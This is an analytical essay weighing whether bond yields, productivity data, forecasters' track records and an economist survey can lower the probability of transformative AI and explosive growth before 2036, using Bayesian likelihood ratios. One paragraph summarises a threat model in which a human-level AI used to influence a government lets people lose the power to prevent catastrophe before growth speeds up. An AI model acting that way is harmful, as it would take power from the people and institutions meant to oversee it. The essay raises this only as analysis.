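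The companies also don't need explosive growth to make their investment worthwhile. In the model, they want about $1.7 trillion of capital after the first boom. That capital has to earn 40 percent a year to cover wear and investors' returns, which is about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of American GDP. This is an enormous amount for one industry, but an economy growing at an ordinary rate could provide it. Elon Musk forecast in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, but even that implies growth of only 12 to 15 percent a year.

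Share prices do not give a probability of explosive growth either. In the part of Wachter and Wachter's model that determines returns, a claim on all future consumption is worth 49.5 times current consumption regardless of the chance of a boom, as in the simpler share-price formula when σ is 1. This is hard to reconcile with how they infer a 4 percent yearly chance of a boom from high share prices.

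Differences in share prices between companies might be more informative. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AGI, interest rates would be high, shares in AI and whatever complements it would be expensive, and shares in companies that AI could replace would be cheap. That pattern would be better evidence than high AI share prices alone, but it could also appear if investors expected AI to replace many companies while the economy grew by only 4 percent a year.

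## Have macroeconomic forecasters foreseen past breaks in growth?

Bond prices reflect expectations about growth only indirectly, but government agencies and professional economists publish forecasts of it. Most expect the American economy to grow by about 2 to 2.5 percent a year for the rest of this decade. Such forecasters have usually missed large changes in growth, so their forecasts are weaker evidence against transformative AI before 2036 than they would otherwise be.

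A structural break is a lasting change in an economy's trend growth rate, whereas a recession is a temporary fall in output. Suppose output normally grows by 2 percent a year. In a recession it might fall by 3 percent, and people would notice within months. If trend growth instead rose permanently to 3 percent, output would be only about 1 percent above the old trend after one year, but 34 percent above it after 30 years.

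Small breaks are hard to see at first because growth varies so much anyway. In a typical year, growth in American output per hour is about 1.5 percentage points above or below its trend. The average over *n* years has a typical error of 1.5/√*n*, so a shift of *d* points reaches twice that error after about

*n* = (2 × 1.5/*d*)²

years. A shift of 1.5 points takes four years to stand out and a shift of one point takes nine. The rise of 0.7 points in American productivity growth since 2019 would take about 18. These figures assume that forecasters know the old trend exactly and know when the shift began, so in practice they need longer. A jump to 30 percent growth would be obvious almost at once, but by then nobody would need a forecast.

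### American productivity since 1973

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected estimates of trend productivity growth that forecasters had published at the time. For the slowdown of 1973, the only fairly regular series comes from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. In early 1970 the council put the trend at 2.8 percent a year. It lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, which is about what the trend turned out to be. Academic economists did not begin to agree that productivity growth had slowed until the late 1970s.

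Estimates for the 1995 acceleration also come from the Congressional Budget Office and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed now runs.

| Early in | Congressional Budget Office (% a year) | Council of Economic Advisers (% a year) | Survey of Professional Forecasters (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
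| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, but two of the three estimates had hardly moved by early 1999. In 1997 Alan Blinder, recently vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, estimated trend productivity growth at 1.1 percent.

Poor data explain much of the delay. In January 1997, official figures showed that output per hour had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996. Two years later, the figure for 1996 was 2.5 percent. Edge and colleagues find no sign of an acceleration in the data available before 1999, so forecasters who trusted the statistics had no reason to announce a boom. Economists today have a milder version of the same problem, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics is still making sizeable revisions to the figures for 2024.

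A simple rule describes how forecasters changed their minds. Each year they moved part of the way from their old estimate of the trend towards the latest growth figure:

*ĝ*ₜ = *ĝ*ₜ₋₁ + λ(*x*ₜ − *ĝ*ₜ₋₁),

where *ĝ* is the estimated trend, *x* is the latest growth in output per hour and λ is about 0.115. Someone who began with an estimate of 1.3 percent and then saw growth of 3 percent every year would estimate 1.5 percent after one year, 2.1 percent after five and 2.5 percent after ten. With the figures available at the time, the rule reproduces every turning point in the professional forecasters' estimates between 1995 and 2004.

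Such caution makes sense if the trend rarely changes much. With yearly noise of 1.5 points, a λ of 0.115 is the best choice when the trend typically drifts by about 0.2 points a year, or about half a point over nine years because the yearly changes partly cancel. Forecasting this way in effect rules out explosive growth before considering AI.

Slow learning could affect bond yields too. Edge and colleagues built a model in which productivity growth rises permanently. If people recognise the change immediately, long-term real interest rates rise. If they learn at the pace of actual forecasters, rates rise only gradually, as in the late 1990s. People in the model learn only from past productivity figures, but real investors can also watch AI systems improve.

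Forecasters had barely accepted the faster trend when it ended. In early 2004 their estimates of trend growth in output per hour ranged from 2.1 to 2.6 percent a year, but actual growth averaged only about 1.4 percent from 2005 to 2018. Those who predicted around 2000 that the faster rate would last were right for a few years and then wrong for more than a decade. If forecasters had revised their estimates at the same pace as before, they would have taken almost six years to close half the gap between their estimates and the new trend.

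None of these forecasters predicted any of the three shifts, each of roughly 1.5 points. They recognised the first two about five years late.

### Fast-growing countries and the Industrial Revolution

Growth changes much more abruptly in poorer countries, and forecasters have done no better there. Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, blame many of the great forecasting errors of the past half-century on extrapolating recent growth. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Until the end of the 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting everyone else. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated for 22 years, and nobody in 1980 was predicting the stagnation.

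Their alternative is to assume that unusual growth will fade. Across countries, only about 0.3 of a point of each extra point of growth in one decade carries over to the next. If the average country grows by 2 percent a year, the best guess for one that has been growing by 8 percent is therefore

2 + 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 3.8 percent.

The International Monetary Fund's forecasts in 2013 implied that almost half of any difference would persist, whereas about a quarter had persisted over similar periods in the past.

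Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's income per head grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, although the method counts only episodes of at least eight years, and some were still under way. All but two of the episodes that had ended gave way to slower growth, typically about 2 percent a year. This record is a good reason to doubt that a boom will last, but it does not help predict when one will start. Earlier research they cite found that neither good policies nor reforms explained the timing of most accelerations.

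Explosive growth would be far faster than any episode on the same list. The fastest, in Trinidad and Tobago from 2002, averaged 9.8 percent a year in a small country that could import technology and sell to a much larger world economy. The United States and France have no breaks by this method, which generally ignores changes of less than 2 percentage points.

Assuming that growth will continue at its past rate has worked very well in the richest countries. Extending Denmark's average growth from 1890 to 1916, 1.9 percent a year, would have predicted its income per head in 2010 to within 1 percent. Pritchett and Summers warn that this success depends on past growth having been close to the world average. Still, a forecaster who never predicts a break in a rich country will nearly always be right, and will learn very little about how to recognise the exceptions.

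The Industrial Revolution was such an exception, and the leading economists who lived through it did not foresee sustained growth. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pushing wages back towards subsistence. David Ricardo thought that the shortage of good land would eventually reduce profits until investment stopped. In 1848, when Britain already had thousands of miles of railway, John Stuart Mill still expected growth to end in a "stationary state". Their error is partly understandable, because British income per head had grown by well under 1 percent a year during the early decades. But this is the only break since economics began as large as the one Karnofsky's definition describes.

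### Recessions, an easier test

Recessions should be much easier to predict than breaks in growth. They are common, forecasters have studied dozens of them, and forecasts need to look only a year or so ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared average private forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as any year in which output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 yearly observations, or 11.7 percent.

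| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Chance of a recession when forecasters expected growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 11.4 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 10.9 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 5.8 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 3.0 |

The last column is calculated from their counts. In April of the year before, learning that forecasters expected growth would have lowered the estimated chance of a recession only from 11.7 to 11.4 percent. Such forecasts became informative only once the year in question had begun. The IMF's own forecasts were about equally poor, and its record looks worse in a wider group of countries. An economist quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019) calculated that the fund had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they occurred.

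Forecasters usually lowered their forecasts before a recession, but by far too little. In April of the year before, their growth forecasts for the recession year averaged about 3 percent, almost 6 percentage points too high.

Forecasters might have avoided predicting recessions because a false alarm may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than missing a recession that everyone else missed too. An and colleagues therefore also examined booms, which are less embarrassing to predict. Forecasters missed those too, and even in December of a boom year their growth estimates were about 1.5 points too low. This suggests that they mainly lacked information, or relied on models that always return the economy to normal growth.

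Transformative AI could be easier to foresee than a recession, because anyone can test AI systems and count data centres, whereas a financial panic may give no warning. But macroeconomic forecasters would have to use that evidence, and their usual methods rely mostly on past output. Their failure to predict a break is therefore weak evidence that none is coming. The rarity of breaks is a better reason to doubt that one is coming.

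### Forecast intervals for the long run

Some economists publish a range of long-run growth rates with a probability attached. A 68 percent interval, for example, should contain the actual outcome about two times in three. These ranges could in principle show how likely explosive growth is, but they depend heavily on what the economists allow to change.

*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) introduced a widely used method for estimating the range of likely outcomes in long-run forecasts. A century of yearly data contains only a few independent observations of 25-year growth, so the method focuses on slow movements in the data. It also allows for drift in average growth, which widens the range.

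Lunsford and West (2023) tested models of this kind on 23 mostly developed countries. For each country, they made forecasts up to 50 years ahead from some date after the First World War, using only earlier data, and compared them with what happened. The NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that the models that did best project long-run growth of 1.5 percent a year, with a 68 percent interval of 0.7 to 2.3 percent. The data begin in the 1870s at the earliest, after the Industrial Revolution, so they include no change on that scale.

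Nordhaus, who devised the singularity tests, helped to produce a growth forecast with a wider range for the whole world. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus forecast that global income per head would grow by 2.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They considered growth much more uncertain than existing forecasts implied.

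Even one decade of explosive growth would be an extreme outcome on this forecast. If income per head grew by 30 percent a year for ten years and by 2 percent a year for the other eighty, growth over the ninety years would average about 4.8 percent a year. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the central forecast, and under a normal distribution the chance of an average at least that high is less than 1 percent. The chance of such a decade beginning before 2036 would be even smaller.

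The result should not carry much weight. A standard deviation describes the middle of a distribution fairly well, but the chance of an extreme outcome depends on the shape of the tail, and modern data contain no explosive growth to estimate it from. A differently shaped distribution with the same standard deviation could make that chance several times larger. These intervals are useful for deciding whether a pension system can survive slow growth, but they can't tell us much about whether AI will change the process that produced the data, because they are mostly based on the assumption that it won't.

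### What economists expect from AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and others directly about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin and Trammell, 2026) reports the results. The main sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

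Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. It must do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave it an average chance of 14 percent, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

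The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in American GDP, overall and on the assumption of rapid progress.

| Group | 2025–29, overall (%) | 2025–29, rapid progress (%) | 2045–49, overall (%) | 2045–49, rapid progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

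Even with AI that outperforms people at most work, the median economist expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. No group's median forecast is close to 30 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that many economists cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, and some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

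Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into a single distribution. If progress is rapid, that distribution implies a 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 6.4 percent a year in 2025–29, and the same chance that it will exceed 8.4 percent in 2045–49. Multiplying by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about 1.4 percent for each. The AI experts considered extreme growth more likely, and in the rapid scenario they gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10 percent or more.

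The survey did not measure the probability of explosive growth. Respondents gave only a middle forecast and the limits of an 80 percent range, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the answers. The questions were also about the United States, and neither of the five-year periods they covered includes 2035. The economists presumably thought 30 percent growth before 2036 much less likely than 1.4 percent, but someone who gave it a 5 percent chance could have reported the same three numbers as someone who gave it none.

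The survey has weaknesses too. The institute invited 4,866 experts, but the final group of economists included only two from its list of famous economists. Respondents needed about eight hours to finish, and the website prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have drawn their forecasts towards those rates. A separate 2025 Clark Center poll of leading economists found agreement that AI would raise growth but great uncertainty about how much.

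Some researchers who focus on explosive growth think it is far more likely. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance at about 50 percent by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. That estimate covers a much longer period.

News about AI capabilities might not bring the two camps together. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3 percent, and disagreement about growth at a given level of AI accounted for 16 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some respondents may have imagined more powerful systems than others when they read the same description, which would exaggerate the disagreement about economics.

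Economists' forecasts of ordinary growth are therefore compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. AI that matched the description of the rapid scenario would come close to meeting his detailed definition, which mostly concerns capabilities. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance by 2030 on average, with a median of 10 percent, and 2030 is five years before the forecast period ends. Respondents were choosing the closest of three descriptions, so these figures include some futures in which AI falls short of Karnofsky's definition.

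## How far can this evidence lower a probability?

Ordinary growth and moderate bond yields are more likely if transformative AI is decades away than if it will arrive before 2036, so observing them should lower anyone's probability of the earlier arrival. How far it should fall depends on how much transformative AI would affect growth and yields nine years before it arrived.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that look identical to someone who knows a lot about AI but nothing about the economy. Transformative AI arrives before 2036 in 200 of them, or 20 percent. Suppose the economy of late 2026 looks ordinary in 40 percent of those 200 worlds and in 90 percent of the other 800. The economy then looks ordinary in 80 + 720 = 800 worlds, and transformative AI arrives before 2036 in 80 of those. Someone who learns that the economy looks ordinary should therefore lower their probability of transformative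 AI before 2036 from 20 percent to 10 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example it is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, and multiplying those odds by 0.44 gives 0.11, which is a probability of 10 percent. Someone who starts at 30 percent needs a ratio of 0.26 to reach 10 percent, and someone who starts at 50 percent needs a ratio of 0.11.

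People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Strictly, this is false. If a warning sign would raise the probability of an event, its absence must lower it, though perhaps by very little. Let *d* be the chance that the economy would already show signs of transformative AI if it were coming, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it were not. The likelihood ratio for an economy with no such signs is

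(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

Without false alarms, *d* has to be at least 56 percent to lower a probability from 20 to 10 percent. It has to be at least 74 percent if the starting probability is 30 percent, and at least 89 percent if it is 50 percent.

Recession forecasts show how much the strength of evidence depends on its timing. By An, Jalles and Loungani's counts, a forecast of continued growth made in April of the year before had a likelihood ratio of 0.97 for a recession, so it barely lowered the odds of one. For a forecast made in October of the year itself, the ratio was 0.24.

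### A ratio for each kind of evidence

Nobody has published likelihood ratios for transformative AI. The ranges below are rough judgements, and readers who disagree with the reasons can change the numbers. For these ranges, transformative AI means explosive growth that begins before 2036.

The likelihood ratio for Nordhaus's indicators is 0.6 to 0.9. A gradual path to explosive growth by 2036 would already show clearly in these indicators, but a late, sudden change might not. The ratio is therefore roughly the fraction of someone's original probability that depended on a sudden change. That fraction is probably more than half, because most arguments for explosive growth this soon rely on a sudden change.

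**Productivity: 0.7 to 1.** The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected output per hour to grow by 2.0 percent a year around 2030 if AI progress is slow and 3.2 percent if it is rapid. Actual growth over the past year was 2.4 percent. If growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1.5 points and follows a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio between those two forecasts is

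exp{−[(2.4 − 3.2)² − (2.4 − 2.0)²]/(2 × 1.5²)} ≈ 0.90.

If a gradual approach to explosive growth would already have raised the trend to 4.5 percent, the ratio for that path is 0.39. For a sudden change after 2030, the ratio is about one.

**Real yields** give a ratio between 0.6 and 1. If transformative AI is coming soon, moderate yields mean that investors have missed it, or that they have noticed and yields have not responded. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that investors would by now have noticed and thought it likely enough to have a clear effect on yields, and that yields would then rise in four cases out of five. The fifth case allows for possibilities such as the model reported by Marginal Revolution, in which AI lowers the safe rate. Then *d* is 40 percent and the ratio is about 0.6. For someone who doubts that bond investors think nine years ahead, the ratio is close to one.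 The rise in yields during 2026 is another reason to avoid the bottom of the range.

**Economists' forecasts (0.7 to 1).** These forecasts deserve little weight as warnings of a break in growth, because macroeconomic forecasters have usually missed such breaks. But the economists surveyed also gave reasons why very capable AI might not produce rapid growth, including the slow spread of earlier technologies, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. These are arguments about how economies work, and they should lower the probability for people who had not already considered them.

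### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the four lowest ratios (0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7) gives about 0.18, which would lower a probability of 30 percent to 7 percent. A sceptic might therefore conclude that the evidence can put the probability below ten percent.

Multiplying the four kinds of evidence together would be correct only if they were independent once we know whether transformative AI is coming, and they are not. Investors and forecasters read the same productivity releases, and Nordhaus's indicators come largely from the same national accounts. More importantly, a late, sudden change would be absent from nearly all of them for the same reason.

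The table shows how this changes the calculation, assuming that a gradual path and a sudden one are equally likely if explosive growth is coming before 2036. Each figure is the chance that the evidence would still look ordinary in 2026.

| Evidence | Gradual path (%) | Sudden path (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's indicators | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Productivity | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Real yields | 40 | 80 | 60 |
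| Economists' forecasts | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| All four together | 1 | 80 | 41 |

The averages match the four lowest ratios, but the chance that all the evidence looks ordinary is 41 percent instead of 18 percent. The evidence almost rules out the gradual path, but most of the probability of the sudden path remains. Yields are the only evidence in the table that might reveal a sudden change, because investors can look at AI systems as well as past output.

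Dietrich and List (2004) proved a similar result about juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In the classical theory, a majority of competent, independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But if all the jurors have seen the same evidence, the chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In the same way, a thousand economists studying the national accounts before a sudden change would give little more protection against misleading evidence than ten.

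Dependence can also be expressed as a smaller number of sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as fewer independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally precise sources whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent sources. If ρ is 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

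Experts can be dependent simply because they know the same things. Clemen (1987) examined this problem in *Combining Overlapping Information*. If two forecasters have each studied ten years of data and eight of those years are the same, they have seen twelve years between them, not twenty.

### Results under two readings of the evidence

The table of gradual and sudden paths is based on a fairly generous reading of the economic evidence, which gives a combined ratio of 0.41. A less generous reader might think that nine tenths of the ways to reach explosive growth by 2036 are late and sudden, and that bond yields would give no warning of them, which would make the combined ratio about 0.90.

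| Starting probability (%) | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Generous reading (%) | Less generous reading (%) | Generous ratios wrongly multiplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.63 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 29 | 47 | 15 |

Under the generous reading, someone who starts at 20 percent ends just below 10 percent. Someone who starts at 30 percent ends at 15 percent, and would get below 10 percent only by treating the evidence as independent.

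The result for 20 percent is fragile because it assumes that the data would certainly have looked ordinary if transformative AI were not coming. But yields or productivity can look unusual for other reasons, such as a large government deficit. If there had been a 10 percent chance of unusual data for such reasons, the ratio would be 0.45 and the final probability just over 10 percent.

The calculation also leaves out economic evidence that points the other way. AI companies' spending on data centres is macroeconomic evidence too, just like the capital share, and it is more likely if transformative AI is close. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for that spending would raise the final probability from 9 to 11 percent. A sceptic who counts low yields has to count this spending as well, although companies might also spend heavily in pursuit of AI that is profitable but not transformative.

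### Explosive growth or AI able to do most human work

All of these ratios are for explosive growth. The same evidence is much weaker against AI that can do most human work, because such AI might exist for years before growth speeds up.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected it to assist with only about 24 percent of working hours that year. The median forecast for labour's share of output was 52 percent, compared with 55 percent if AI progress were slow. If those economists are right, economic statistics would look fairly ordinary even after the technology had arrived, so ordinary statistics in 2026 are at most weak evidence against its arrival by 2035.

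Suppose someone gives AI able to do most human work a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2036, and thinks that in one third of those cases explosive growth would also begin by then. Explosive growth therefore starts at 10 percent. Apply the generous ratio of 0.41 to the cases with explosive growth and 0.95 to the cases without it:

| Outcome before 2036 | Before the evidence (%) | Ratio | After the evidence (%) |
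|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI, with explosive growth | 10 | 0.41 | 4 |
| Such AI, without explosive growth | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| No such AI | 70 | 1 | 75 |

The probability of explosive growth falls by more than half, but the probability of the technology falls only from 30 to about 25 percent. Showing that explosive growth is unlikely therefore does little to refute Karnofsky's forecast, which is mostly about capabilities.

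Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes a related argument that people may lose the power to prevent a catastrophe before AI's abilities speed up economic growth. He imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which would be far too expensive to replace most workers but might still be worth using to influence a government. As a historical comparison, he cites European empires, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He admits that the argument is inconclusive and that growth could accelerate first.

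Measured growth might stay moderate even after AI had transformed production. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that growth in real consumption is an average of individual goods' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose robots increase the supply of some goods by 50 percent a year, but those goods become so cheap that they make up only 10 percent of spending. If the other 90 percent goes on new goods whose supply grows by 1 percent a year, measured growth is 5.9 percent. Trammell thinks that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring explosive growth in prosperity without explosive growth in GDP, or the reverse. Adding another growth-based indicator would not correct this problem, because it would rest on the same assumption that AI's effects appear as measured growth.

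### Updating a probability and producing one

A likelihood ratio shows how far to move a probability but not where to start. *Critical Notice*, a review of the philosopher Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, describes this as a trade-off between two approaches to evidence. Researchers who compare only likelihoods don't need a starting probability. Bayesians can say how strongly to believe a hypothesis, but they often have no starting probability that isn't arbitrary. A claim that macroeconomic evidence puts transformative AI below ten percent is a claim about belief, so it depends partly on a starting probability that comes from outside that evidence.

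The starting probability must not already reflect the economic evidence. An AI researcher who says 20 percent in December 2026 presumably knows that the economy is growing at an ordinary rate. If that knowledge has already lowered the estimate, applying the ratio of 0.41 would count it twice. The researcher would have to work out what the estimate would have been without any economic data, which is hard to do honestly.

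Some economic methods produce a probability directly. If an economist could infer one from bond yields, it would reflect investors' overall opinion, including whatever they know about AI itself. It would therefore make more sense to average it with other forecasts than to treat it as one more likelihood ratio. If investors' probability were 5 percent and another forecaster's were 20 percent, the average would fall below ten percent only if investors received more than two thirds of the weight. At present, yields are too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 5 percent from zero or ten percent.

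Long-run growth statistics produce much lower probabilities. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus's forecast, for example, implies a chance of less than 1 percent for a decade of explosive growth this century. Recent years of ordinary growth would barely change that forecast, because the model already gives ordinary growth a high probability. Someone who gives equal weight to this forecast and one of 20 percent ends up at about ten percent, and has to defend those weights with evidence about AI.
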